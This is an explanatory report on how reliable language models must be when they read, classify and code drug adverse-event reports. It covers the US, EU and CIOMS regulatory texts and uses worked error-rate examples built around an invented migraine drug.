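# Reliability requirements for language models used in drug safety surveillance

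## How drug safety reports are handled and where language models enter

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines, mainly after they reach the market. It relies on individual case safety reports (ICSRs), each a structured record of one patient's suspected reaction to a medicine. Companies and regulators process millions of these reports a year, and many begin as free text in an e-mail, a call transcript or a journal article. Large language models, programs that learn to read and write from large amounts of text, can now do part of this work by finding adverse events (any harmful occurrence in a patient who took a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it), filling in forms and sorting cases by urgency. How reliable a model must be depends on which step it performs and on who, if anyone, checks the result.

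Medicines need monitoring after approval because clinical trials are small and short, and their entry rules exclude many of the people who will later take the drug. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, gives these limits as the reason rare or delayed harms may appear only once a drug is widely used. For example, if a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 75% chance of including no cases.

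The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and the disaster revealed how little countries knew about one another's cases. The World Health Organization (WHO) responded in 1968 with a programme for sharing them, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025). The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) wrote that guidance with regulators, companies and academics.

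### Who reports, and how many reports there are

Patients, their families, doctors, pharmacists and nurses all send reports. The companies that sell medicines must pass on what they learn. They must also search medical articles, because a published description of a patient harmed by a drug counts as safety information. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs a literature service that does some of this searching, so that firms selling the same substance do not each enter the same article. The service created over 58,000 cases in its first ten years, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

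The mix of reporters differs considerably between countries. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) found that, among reports with a known reporter type and excluding those for COVID-19 vaccines, consumers wrote 53.4% in the US database, while physicians wrote 70.5% in Japan's. This affects the text a language model receives, because a patient's daughter probably wouldn't write "admitted with palpitations" as a doctor would.

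The three main databases for drug safety reports are FAERS, run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA); the EU's EudraVigilance; and WHO's VigiBase, which collects reports from more than 160 countries.

| Database | Records held | Date of count | Received in 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAERS, on FDA's public dashboard | 32,815,201 reports | 11 March 2026 | 2,081,379 (may still rise) | Lakhan |
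| FAERS, through FDA's open data interface | 26.3 million reports; 20.3 million without duplicates | 31 December 2025 | no figure | Panajotovikj and Mestres |
| EudraVigilance | 31,253,245 reports on 17,898,709 cases | 31 December 2025 | 1,765,581 (after approval only) | EMA |
| VigiBase | 42.4 million reports; 39.5 million without duplicates | 31 December 2025 | no figure | Panajotovikj and Mestres |

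These totals can't be meaningfully added together, because about 11.1 million reports are in both VigiBase and FAERS and because the databases count different units. EudraVigilance counts the first report and each later update separately, so it holds roughly seven reports for every four cases. A similar difference may explain the gap between the two US totals, since Lakhan counted reports rather than cases on the dashboard. A much larger US figure of about 6 million reports a year also circulates, but FDA gave that number for seven databases combined, including those for medical devices, food and animal drugs.

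### One report, from e-mail to database

Suppose this message reaches the enquiries desk of a company that sells Brenavil, an invented tablet for preventing migraine:

> Can my mother take half a Brenavil? She is 71 and started on one a day last Tuesday. On Friday evening her heart was pounding and she was too dizzy to stand, so we drove her to the emergency department. They did a heart tracing and she was kept in overnight. She stopped the tablets on Saturday and feels fine now. Helen Marsh

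Someone first has to notice that the daughter's e-mail, which asks about a dose, is also a safety report. In *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*, Ball and Dal Pan (2022), both at FDA, list the four elements that oblige a company to prepare a case report: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, an adverse reaction and a suspect product. The e-mail contains all four: Helen Marsh, her mother, the pounding heart with dizziness, and Brenavil. The case is therefore valid, and an EMA presentation on the EU rules states that only valid cases qualify for expedited reporting. If she had written only that "some people get palpitations on this", the case would not be valid because it would have no identifiable patient.

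The next step is to check for duplicates, since the hospital doctor or a pharmacist may have reported the same episode. Staff or software compare age, sex, drug, event and dates, and link the records that match. A missed duplicate makes one patient look like two, while a false match hides one patient's case in another's record. The false match is the worse error when the hidden case is the unusual one. If Helen Marsh later answers a question from the company, her answer is added to the existing case as a follow-up report.

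Extraction then copies the details from the message into fields. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists the US fields in *§ 314.80 Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*. They include the patient's age, sex and weight; the dose, dates and reason for treatment; the lot number; other medicines; relevant tests; and whether the event eased when the patient stopped the drug or returned when the patient took it again. Helen Marsh supplies perhaps half of this, some of it indirectly. For example, "last Tuesday" can be turned into a date only by using the date of her e-mail. Missing details are common. Lakhan found no age in 38.5% of US reports, and Panajotovikj and Mestres found a weight in only 21.6% of the reports they studied, so a model that always fills in every field is making up some of the answers.

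A human or automatic coder translates the daughter's words into MedDRA, the standard medical dictionary for adverse events. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* describes its five levels: lowest level terms, preferred terms, high-level terms, high-level group terms and, at the top, system organ classes such as cardiac disorders. "Her heart was pounding" would normally become the preferred term *Palpitations*, and "too dizzy to stand" would become *Dizziness*. Anyone who later looks for cases of palpitations will search by that term, and may miss a case coded under the wrong one.

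Then the company must decide whether the case is serious. In US law an adverse event is serious if it results in any of these:

- death
- a life-threatening event, meaning that the patient was at immediate risk of death from the event as it actually happened
- admission to hospital, or a longer stay for someone already there
- persistent or significant disability or incapacity
- a congenital anomaly or birth defect

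An important medical event that doesn't result in one of the listed outcomes can also count as serious if, on medical judgment, it may endanger the patient and may need treatment to prevent one of them. The eCFR's examples include convulsions that do not lead to hospital admission. The EU uses essentially the same criteria. Seriousness is different from severity. For example, an intense headache that passes at home is severe but usually not serious.

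Only the hospital criterion applies to Helen Marsh's mother, and the evidence for it is the phrase "was kept in overnight", in the fourth sentence after a question about dosage. The phrase doesn't quite prove that she was admitted, because hospitals sometimes keep patients for observation without formally admitting them. A careful case handler would treat the stay as an admission and ask the daughter to confirm it.

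Expectedness is whether the drug's current labelling already lists the event. If the Brenavil label mentions dizziness but not palpitations, the palpitations are unexpected. The US test also considers severity. If a label lists only hepatitis or raised liver enzymes, hepatic necrosis (death of liver tissue) is still unexpected because it is more severe, so matching words is not enough to judge expectedness.

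These two judgments set the deadline. In the US, the company has 15 calendar days from first receiving the information to report an event that is both serious and unexpected, and another 15 days to report any new information on it. Other cases go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and annual after that. A quarterly report is due within 30 days of the quarter's end, and an annual one within 60 days of the anniversary of approval.

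In the EU, this deadline does not depend on expectedness. Serious cases are due within 15 days, and non-serious cases from within the European Economic Area (EEA) are due within 90. EMA counts the day of receipt as day 0 when it checks whether companies report on time. A revised international guideline on case reports keeps 15 calendar days as the general limit for expedited cases. It took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026 as EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), and FDA's *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026) brought the same text into US guidance that month.

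Causality assessment is the judgment of how likely it is that Brenavil caused the palpitations. Assessors look at the timing (three days after the first tablet), the recovery after she stopped, and other explanations such as an existing heart condition. Ball and Dal Pan describe the process as still mainly a matter of expert judgment. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) distinguishes an adverse event, which needs no causal link to the medicine, from an adverse drug reaction, which needs at least a reasonable suspicion of one. US law requires a company to report an unprompted message like this one whether or not anybody thinks the drug was responsible. For cases from studies after approval, the 15-day duty applies only if the company sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event.

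Someone then writes the narrative, a short prose account of the case. The company sends it with the coded fields in a standard electronic format and may write back to Helen Marsh to ask for missing information.

The case joins others in a database, which analysts search for signals, meaning information that suggests a new or changed risk and deserves investigation. One common method takes the share of a drug's reports that mention an event and divides it by the same share for other drugs. If palpitations appear in 3% of Brenavil reports and 1% of reports for other drugs, the ratio is 3. Panajotovikj and Mestres counted a drug and event as a statistical signal when the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this ratio was above 1 and at least five reports supported the pair. Under a rule like that, a new drug with four reports of palpitations would need one more, such as Helen Marsh's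 e-mail, to meet the minimum number of reports.

Few potential signals lead to regulatory action. EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025 for medicines with EU-wide approval. The EU's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, some of them from national agencies, and recommended a change to the product information in response to 26 of them. In the US, a drug's appearance in the FDA's quarterly list, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, means only that the agency is evaluating a signal. The evaluation may lead to no action, a new warning on the label, or withdrawal from the market.

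### Drafting a field, or deciding whether anyone looks

Language models can be used in nearly all of these steps. The early uses of generative models that CIOMS lists include screening the literature and social media, summarising case narratives and drafting follow-up letters to reporters. FDA has AI tools for redacting and digitising reports, according to the agency's page on its monitoring system. Kim and colleagues reviewed 83 studies published between January 2022 and March 2026 and found the work concentrated in extraction and classification. Most of those studies tested models on past data or benchmarks, or were proofs of concept. It is harder to know what companies use, because many probably buy the software from vendors who publish no description of it.

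How reliable a model needs to be depends more on how its output is used than on what the task is called. At almost every step, a model can either prepare something for a person or determine whether and how soon a person sees the case.

| Step | The model drafts | The model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | highlights a possible adverse event | files the e-mail as an ordinary enquiry |
| Validity | points to the four elements | closes the case as invalid |
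| Duplicate check | lists likely matches | merges two records |
| Extraction and coding | fills fields, proposes MedDRA terms | sends its own entries on without review |
| Seriousness and expectedness | proposes a criterion and quotes the text behind it | sets the deadline and the place in the queue |
| Causality | collects timing and other explanations | drops a study case as unrelated |
| Narrative and follow-up | writes the account and a letter | rules that no follow-up is needed |
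| Signal detection | summarises a group of cases | picks which cases an analyst reads |

A person can correct an error in the middle column if they compare the draft with the original message. Errors in the right-hand column are harder to correct. If a model files Helen Marsh's e-mail as a dosage question, a pharmacist answers the question and the safety department never hears about her mother. Later checks cannot catch the error because they cover only cases that reach the safety department.

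Drafting can also influence a decision without anyone noticing. If the next program judges seriousness from extracted fields, anything the extraction leaves out affects that judgment, even though extraction looks like drafting.

Suppose a model condenses the e-mail to "71-year-old woman attended the emergency department with palpitations and dizziness three days after starting Brenavil. Heart tracing done. Drug stopped, patient recovered." Every statement is true, but the summary omits the overnight stay. An emergency department visit without admission does not meet the hospital criterion, and nothing else in the summary meets any other seriousness criterion, so a seriousness step that works correctly will still return "non-serious". A crude safety check that searches the original e-mail for "admitted" or "hospitalised" would miss the error, because the e-mail contains neither word.

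If a model marks a serious case as non-serious, the EU reporting deadline moves from 15 days to 90. In the US, the case loses its 15-day deadline and waits for a periodic report, which could take about four months for a new drug and about fourteen for one approved more than three years ago. An analyst who filters the database for serious cases will not find it. If software then writes the narrative from the same fields, a reviewer who reads only the finished record will see a consistent account and have no reason to question it. If this is the only error on a form with twenty fields, the model still scores 95% on field-by-field accuracy.

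### Counting the errors

Evaluations of such systems sort each decision into one of four groups. Take "serious" as the target. A true positive (TP) is a serious case that the system flags as serious, and a false negative (FN) is a serious case that it misses, like the one above. A false positive (FP) is a non-serious case that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a non-serious case that it leaves alone. The usual measures follow from these counts:

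- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of true target cases that the system finds: TP / (TP + FN).
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true target cases: TP / (TP + FP).
- Specificity is the share of non-target cases that the system correctly leaves alone: TN / (TN + FP).
- Prevalence is the share of target cases among all the cases that the system sees: (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN).
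- F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is popular because it is a single figure, but it weights precision and recall equally, which is a weakness in drug safety work. A system with 95% recall and 70% precision has an F1 of 0.81, and so does a system with 70% recall and 95% precision. Out of 100 serious cases, the first misses 5 and the second misses 30. Ball and Dal Pan use F1 for comparison but suggest that recall may matter more when the task is to identify events that a company must report. They still consider false positives a problem, because needless reports add noise that makes real signals harder to detect.

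Precision and F1 also depend on how common adverse events are in the test set. In an inbox of 10,000 messages, 100 of which describe an adverse event, a model with 90% recall and 95% specificity would find 90 of the 100 and raise 495 false alarms, giving it a precision of 15% and an F1 of 0.26. On a test set of the same size where half the messages describe adverse events, the same model would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92, though it would still miss one event in ten. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is an even worse guide, because the model would score 95% in the original inbox and a program that flags nothing would score 99%.

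The relevant prevalence of serious cases is the one in the text the model processes. Serious cases are common in the safety databases, making up 63% of the US reports in Lakhan's count, deaths included, and about three quarters of those EudraVigilance received in 2025. Companies need not send the EU non-serious cases from outside the EEA, which raises the European share. A company's enquiries desk mostly receives questions about doses and deliveries, but occasionally a message mentions an overnight hospital stay several sentences in.

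## What regulators require of automated case handling

If a model files Helen Marsh's e-mail as a dosage question, the company has still received a safety report, and the reporting deadline runs from the day the e-mail arrived. It is harder to say how well the model has to perform, because the relevant texts differ in force. Laws bind the company. Guidance describes how an agency reads the law or what evidence it would like to see, and a company may usually comply with the law in another way. Expert reports carry only the authority of the people who wrote them. An inspector can therefore act on a missed deadline, but a company breaks no rule by departing from a recommendation in a draft.

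### The company answers for its software

In the US, the regulation on reporting after approval (§ 314.80) requires a company to promptly review all the adverse event information it receives, from any source, and to have written procedures for receiving, evaluating and reporting it. FDA may withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to keep the required records or make the required reports. The regulation has no exception for software errors. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance, states in a footnote that companies remain responsible for safety surveillance and reporting "regardless of the technology utilized".

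In the EU, Directive 2001/83/EC obliges the marketing authorisation holder, the company legally responsible for a medicine, to record all suspected adverse reactions that come to its attention. The EU's good pharmacovigilance practice (GVP) modules explain how to meet this and related duties. In these modules, "shall" usually marks a legal requirement and "should" usually marks guidance. Module VI, on case reports, recommends checking the quality of data entry, either systematically or at random. A company may pay a contractor to handle its cases but remains responsible for them, and the same reasoning applies to a model it rents from a vendor.

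At a meeting with industry, EMA listed Modules I, III, VIII and IX for revision in 2026 without public consultation, and said that revisions to Modules II, IV and VI would go out for public comment. The UK applies its Human Medicines Regulations 2012 together with the EU modules, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has modified for British use.

The EU AI Act is also binding, but most case-handling systems probably fall outside its strictest category. A system can count as high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device that needs outside assessment, or if its use appears on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Sorting drug safety reports is not on that list. The nearest entry covers the triage of patients in emergency healthcare, and a program that ranks reports of past events doesn't decide who gets treatment.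 Software that told people whether a sick relative needed a hospital could count as high-risk. The Act also requires a chatbot that collects reports from patients to make clear that they are talking to a machine.

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for the listed high-risk uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest. A company whose system is on the borderline of high-risk should use the date in the amended Act. For ordinary case intake, whether the system is classified as high-risk matters more than the date.

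### Whether FDA's draft covers case intake

FDA's draft guidance applies to AI that produces information or data to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes AI used for "operational efficiencies", such as internal workflows, resource allocation and drafting regulatory submissions. A software vendor could argue that reading e-mails and filling in forms is an internal workflow.

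The argument is weak because the exclusion covers only uses that do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results, and a lost report of a serious reaction can affect patient safety. The draft's examples of relevant AI uses include "identifying, evaluating, and processing for reporting postmarketing adverse drug experience information", which fairly describes case intake. FDA also defines regulatory decision-making broadly enough to include what companies do to meet their postmarketing requirements, so it does not matter that the company, rather than the agency, decides whether Helen Marsh's e-mail is a case.

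The exclusion covers some tools used around the enquiries desk, such as a model that forecasts next week's e-mail volume so that a manager can plan shifts. A model that decides which e-mails staff open first is harder to classify. It allocates resources, but it can also leave a serious case at the bottom of the queue until most of its 15 days have passed, so a cautious company would not rely on the exclusion.

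FDA encourages companies to ask early if they are unsure about scope, but in pharmacovigilance they have few places to ask. The agency's Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program discusses AI in safety work after approval, but the draft states that companies cannot use it to get advice on compliance. Companies generally do not submit their pharmacovigilance procedures to FDA either, but keep them and produce them on request, for example during an inspection. The draft therefore lets a company complete every step of the assessment on its own. This saves time, but the company may first learn at an inspection that FDA considers its evidence insufficient.

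### Influence, consequence and the seven steps

FDA's method starts from what it calls model risk, the possibility that a model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. Users rate two factors separately, and the risk rises with either. The first is model influence, which is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence. The second is decision consequence, which is the severity and probability of the bad results of a wrong decision.

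The draft has two worked examples, one from a clinical trial and one from a factory. The last two rows below apply the same method to the company that sells Brenavil.

| Use of the model | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's example: AI alone decides which trial participants can go home without 24-hour monitoring for a life-threatening reaction | High | High | High |
| FDA's example: AI checks the fill level of every vial, and staff also measure a sample from each batch | Low | High | Medium |
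| Brenavil: the model files e-mails, and nobody looks for adverse events in those it does not flag | High | High | High |
| Brenavil: a trained person reads every e-mail for adverse events, and the model highlights passages | Low | High | Medium |

The consequence rating is the same in both Brenavil rows because FDA wants it to reflect the decision itself, not how the company uses the model. Adding a human reader can therefore lower the influence rating but never the consequence rating. The loss to consider is a whole group of similar reports, because a model that overlooks "she was kept in overnight" once will probably overlook it in other e-mails too. A company might argue that the consequence is only medium because one lost report rarely changes what anyone knows about a drug, but that argument doesn't account for repeated errors.

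The vial example transfers badly to adverse event detection. Measuring a few vials from a batch works because a fault in the filling machine usually affects many vials, whereas missed adverse events are scattered among thousands of harmless messages. If the model misses 10 of the 100 adverse events in an inbox of 10,000 e-mails, a random check of 5% of the unflagged e-mails would catch an average of 0.5 missed events, and about 60% of the time it would catch none. Such a check can help estimate an error rate over many months, but it does little for a patient whose case the model missed, so it is a poor reason to call the model's influence low.

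The risk rating determines how much evidence the company needs, and FDA sets out seven steps for producing it. For the Brenavil inbox they would look like this:

1. Define the question, for example "Does this message describe an adverse event in someone who took one of our medicines?"
2. Define the context of use: which messages the model reads, what happens to those it flags and those it doesn't, and what other information people use.
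3. Assess the model risk with the two ratings.
4. Write a plan for testing whether the model is good enough for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results, along with any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

The fourth step requires the most work. FDA lists a description of the model and its training data, test data independent of the data used in development, and measures such as recall and precision with confidence intervals. If people work with the model, the company should test the people and the model together. The draft also calls for the dataset behind any pre-trained model, which a company that rents a large language model will struggle to provide because the leading developers do not publish theirs in full. The items apply "as applicable" and in proportion to risk, which allows some flexibility, but FDA does not explain how a company should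 make up for missing information.

If a model fails the seventh step, the company can add other evidence so that decisions rely less on the model, test more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or narrow the use. For example, it could let the model sort product complaints and have a person read everything that mentions a patient. FDA also expects companies to keep checking performance after launch and to manage changes to the model, though its detailed advice on this concerns manufacturing.

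### EMA's two kinds of risk

Two of EMA's scientific committees adopted the final *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* in September 2024, after a public consultation. It sets out the agency's current thinking and creates no duties by itself. EMA uses "high patient risk" for systems whose errors affect people's safety and "high regulatory impact" for those that substantially affect regulatory decisions. An earlier version used the term "high risk". According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the agency changed the wording after the AI Act gave that phrase a legal definition. A system can therefore carry high patient risk in EMA's sense without being high-risk under the Act.

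EMA does not rate case intake on either scale. Helen Marsh's mother has already recovered, so an error in her case can't hurt her much. But it could hurt later patients, who might take Brenavil without a warning that earlier reports would have prompted. EMA's definition includes harm to these patients because it covers any error with consequences for human safety. It seems safest to treat unreviewed intake and seriousness decisions as high patient risk, and spelling suggestions for a narrative as low.

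For high-risk settings of either kind, EMA advises testing on newly collected data that represent the future use, and re-evaluating performance after any non-trivial change to the supporting software or hardware. If the model comes from a third party, EMA expects the manufacturer to have taken the details through the agency's qualification procedure for that specific use. This suits a firm that sells a dedicated case-intake product, but the developer of a general-purpose language model seems to have little reason to go through the procedure for one customer's case intake.

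EMA does not accept a model that keeps learning during a pivotal clinical trial, but the paper's short passage on pharmacovigilance allows that a model might learn continuously to get better at classifying reports and scoring their severity. The company must still validate the model, monitor and document its performance, and include it in the pharmacovigilance system that inspectors examine. Continuous learning is difficult to reconcile with these requirements because the model keeps changing, and the paper does not specify how much re-testing each change would need.

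In pharmacovigilance, to "validate" a system means to show that it does its job. Machine-learning engineers often use "validation" for an earlier stage, in which they compare versions of a model and adjust its settings. FDA does not use the word in the engineers' sense. A vendor that says its model "performed well in validation" may be reporting results on data that helped shape the model, so a buyer should ask for results on a separate test set.

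### The CIOMS report and the guidance to come

The CIOMS Working Group XIV report is the fullest text on AI in drug safety, but it has no legal force. CIOMS set up the group in 2022, with members from regulators, drug companies, universities and pharmacovigilance organisations. CIOMS's *Working Group XIV* page lists twelve meetings between May 2022 and September 2025, some of them hosted by Takeda and Merck KGaA. A draft was open for public comment for nearly six weeks, and the final report was published on 4 December 2025. Its disclaimer attributes the views to the authors alone, not to their employers, so the presence of a regulator's staff in the group does not commit the regulator to those views.

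CIOMS organises its advice around seven principles. Companies should match their controls to the risk, keep people in charge of the system, and show that it gives correct results and holds up when conditions vary. They should also be open about how they use AI, protect patients' data, check that the system treats different groups fairly, and settle who answers for it.

The group compared its principles with those of governments in Europe, North America and Asia-Pacific and of bodies such as WHO, which is probably why they look familiar. The report is more useful than the list of principles suggests, because it applies them to particular tasks. Its eight worked cases include extraction with a large language model, duplicate detection and causality assessment, and it gives separate advice on test sets and human review.

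Drug companies helped to write the report and stand to save money from automation, which is a reason to read it critically. However, the group warned in its founding statement that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could remove the value people add. The report's standing seems likely to grow. In notes of a February 2026 meeting with industry, EMA (2026) called it an important foundation for future regulatory guidance.

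EMA is developing that guidance with the EU's safety committee as a set of questions and answers, a format that lets the agency add new cases later. After the June meeting, EMA (2026) reported that it had begun a survey of stakeholders in May and expected to consult the public on a draft in spring 2027. The proposed EU Biotech Act would require EMA to produce guidance on AI, including for the period after approval, but this requirement would not by itself make the guidance binding on companies. Industry representatives asked what legal status the answers would have under the Act, and the regulators replied only that the answers would contribute to the Act's guidance.

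EMA and FDA have also published ten joint principles for AI in drug development (Al-Faruque, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*, January 2026). The principles include a risk-based approach over a product's whole life, adherence to standards and a clear context of use. These aims are sensible but too general for a company to determine whether its inbox model is allowed to miss one adverse event in ten or one in a hundred. A joint glossary, due in the last quarter of 2026, may be more useful in practice if it settles the meaning of terms such as "validation".

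| Text | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU, US and UK reporting laws | In force | Binding |
| EU AI Act | In force, applies in stages | Binding, but case intake is probably not high-risk |
| EU GVP modules | In use, several due for revision | Guidance that also restates binding law |
| Reflection paper (EMA) | Final, September 2024 | Not binding |
| Guidance on AI and regulatory decisions (FDA) | Draft of January 2025 | Not binding |
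| Joint EMA and FDA principles | Published January 2026 | Not binding |
| AI in pharmacovigilance (CIOMS) | Final, December 2025 | Expert consensus |
| Questions and answers on pharmacovigilance (EMA) | In preparation | Legal status unclear |

The US draft has been slow to progress, and in mid-2026 the web page of FDA's drug centre, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still described it as a draft. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) summarised the centre's plans for the year in July. They include new guidance on submitting postmarketing safety reports electronically, and guidance on software assurance for AI in manufacturing and clinical investigations, but not in pharmacovigilance. Later that month, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among senior staff had made the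 pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. Searches for a newer version of the draft should include both "AI" and "Super Intelligence", the term FDA (2026) now uses for AI under a presidential order.

### Should there be a required accuracy figure?

Neither the reporting laws nor the EMA and FDA texts set a minimum accuracy, recall or precision for case handling, and none of the seven CIOMS principles is a numerical standard. FDA wants stricter acceptance criteria for riskier models. EMA favours thresholds that the developer sets in advance and can relate to the intended use. Both agencies leave the figure to the company.

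The case for an official minimum is that companies could otherwise choose a figure their models already meet. Two firms selling the same substance could then lose very different shares of their reports, and inspectors would have no common standard for objecting. A published minimum would also help small companies, which may have no statistician to work one out. At the February meeting, industry associations asked EMA for more practical help, such as templates, checklists and examples of adequate evidence.

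The regulators answered that many questions depend on context and that very detailed rules may not be feasible. Missing a death is more serious than missing a mild headache already listed on the label, and a weaker model can be acceptable if a person reads every message in the inbox. The law also requires companies to deal with all reports, so an official minimum of 98% could look like permission to miss the other 2%. People who process cases by hand miss some too, but no regulation states how many they may miss.

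The choice of measure is another obstacle. EMA's glossary also warns that accuracy misleads when one class is rare. The agency prefers measures that do not react to such imbalance, and suggests the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect system scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. A program that flags nothing also gets 0 by convention, however high its accuracy. But the coefficient depends on prevalence. The inbox model from the earlier example, with 90% recall and 95% specificity, scores 0.85 if half the messages describe adverse events, and 0.36 if only 1% do. The same model could therefore pass or fail a legal minimum of 0.8, depending on the share of adverse events in the company's test set. The coefficient also doesn't show how many serious cases the model missed.

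These objections rule out a single accuracy figure for all systems. They apply much less to a minimum recall that a company sets and justifies before testing a model on one defined task, such as finding serious cases in the company's own inbox. Such a minimum is useful because the model can fail it. Both agencies' texts point towards this arrangement, and an inspector could reasonably ask when and why the company chose the number.

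### How regulators use these tools themselves

Regulators are adopting the same technology. In June 2025, FDA gave its staff a generative AI assistant called Elsa and listed summarising adverse events among its uses. According to the agency's announcement, Elsa runs in a secure government cloud, and its models do not train on data that companies submit. These safeguards protect confidentiality but do not ensure that summaries are correct. In July 2025, CNN reported that FDA employees had seen Elsa invent studies and misrepresent real ones. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make things up, and FDA's commissioner at the time said that staff did not have to use it.

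A reviewer can catch an invented study fairly easily by searching for it. To notice that a summary omits an adverse event, the reviewer would have to read the original reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

In March 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to combine its separate safety databases. The system uses AI to redact reports and convert documents into digital text. Errors at this stage would reach everyone who uses the database. If software misreads a handwritten "7 March" as "1 March", a reaction that followed the first tablet may seem to have come before it. Later users could then rule out the drug, and they would need the original page to notice the mistake.

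European regulators currently use AI mainly for knowledge searches and personal productivity, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* summary of a 2026 EMA report. Their plans go further, and the uses EMA described in February include screening the literature for case reports, extracting data on reactions and triaging serious reports. EMA and FDA share their experience of this work in a joint group, which the Japanese and Canadian regulators attend as observers.

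The MHRA's October 2026 strategy also includes using AI to identify possible safety problems earlier and making it simpler to report suspected reactions through the UK's Yellow Card scheme (Marshall, 2026, *Regulator to use AI for earlier safety signals and overhaul patient information*). These commitments concern the agency's own work and do not relax the duties of a company that uses a model to read its British enquiries.

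## Setting a numerical requirement for each task

Regulators leave the figure to the company, which should start with the errors the model could make. FDA's matrix rates a whole use of a model as low, medium or high risk. To set a number, a company also needs to know what each kind of error does if nobody notices it, and whether a later step would reveal it. CIOMS lists detectability, alongside impact and likelihood, as a factor to weigh in a risk assessment.

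The table ranks errors from worst to mildest for a system that acts without review. The order is a matter of judgment, and a company that follows up every case might swap neighbouring rows.

| Task | Undetected error | Would a later step catch it? | Figure to set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Closes a real case as invalid | Rarely, unless the reporter writes again | Recall of valid cases |
| Event extraction | Leaves out an event | Only if someone rereads the original | Recall of events |
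| Seriousness | Marks a serious case as non-serious | Sometimes, at follow-up or periodic review, but late | Recall of serious cases |
| Duplicates | Merges two patients into one | Rarely | Precision of merges |
| Coding | Picks the wrong MedDRA term | Sometimes, if the reporter's own words stay in the record | Share of correct terms, with serious terms counted separately |
| Narrative | Omits or invents a fact | Often, if the assessor also has the original | Share of narratives with no such error |
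| Duplicates | Leaves one patient's two reports unlinked | Often, when an analyst reads the cases together | Recall of duplicates |

Duplicates appear twice because the two errors, missed duplicates and false merges, call for opposite requirements. CIOMS considers that missed duplicates have little or no effect on patient safety, but Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* that unlinked reports hamper statistical analysis and may mislead clinical assessment. Both views can be right. A duplicate among five reports on a new drug could create a false signal, but a person who reads all five will probably spot it, whereas a false merge is much harder to spot.

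Software that merges records on its own should meet a high precision requirement, even if recall is much lower as a result. CIOMS describes an early algorithm that found 77% of known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports, with 95% precision, but only 13% among reports on biologics, with 100% precision. Specificity is nearly useless for this task because so few pairs are duplicates. In a database of a million reports, a tenth of which have one duplicate, CIOMS puts the chance that a random pair is a duplicate at 1 in 10 million. A program with 99.99% specificity would wrongly match about 50 million pairs in that database, which contains only about 50,000 true duplicate pairs.

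### Fifty thousand reports a year

Suppose the company that sells Brenavil receives 50,000 reports a year on all its medicines, and 1,000 of them describe a serious event that nobody has labelled as serious, like the overnight stay in Helen Marsh's e-mail. The company wants a model to find those 1,000, and a vendor offers one with 95% recall and 95% specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
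|---|---|---|---|
| Serious event without a label | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| All other reports | 2,450 | 46,550 | 49,000 |
| Total | 3,400 | 46,600 | 50,000 |

The model catches 950 serious cases, misses 50 and raises 2,450 false alarms. Its precision is therefore 28%, because only 950 of its 3,400 flags are correct. Its accuracy is 95%, lower than the 98% of a program that never flags anything. *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (Norén, Meldau and Ellenius, 2025) warns that a model can appear accurate but have limited practical value when the target is rare.

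A precision of 28% may be acceptable. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per report, the flagged reports take about 570 hours a year, while reading all 50,000 would take over 8,300. The 50 misses are a more serious problem than the low precision.

A requirement based on F1 would set the wrong priorities here. Ball and Dal Pan suggest that full automation would need an F1 close to 1.0, and this model scores 0.43. To reach 0.95 at the same recall, it would have to cut its false alarms from 2,450 to 50. That would save reviewers about 400 hours a year, but the model would still miss the same 50 serious cases.

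### From the cost of errors to a threshold

Many models can estimate the probability that a report is a target case, and the company sets the threshold above which a person reviews the report. A lower threshold catches more of the serious cases but also raises more false alarms. CIOMS advises choosing the threshold by weighing the consequences of missed cases against those of false alarms.

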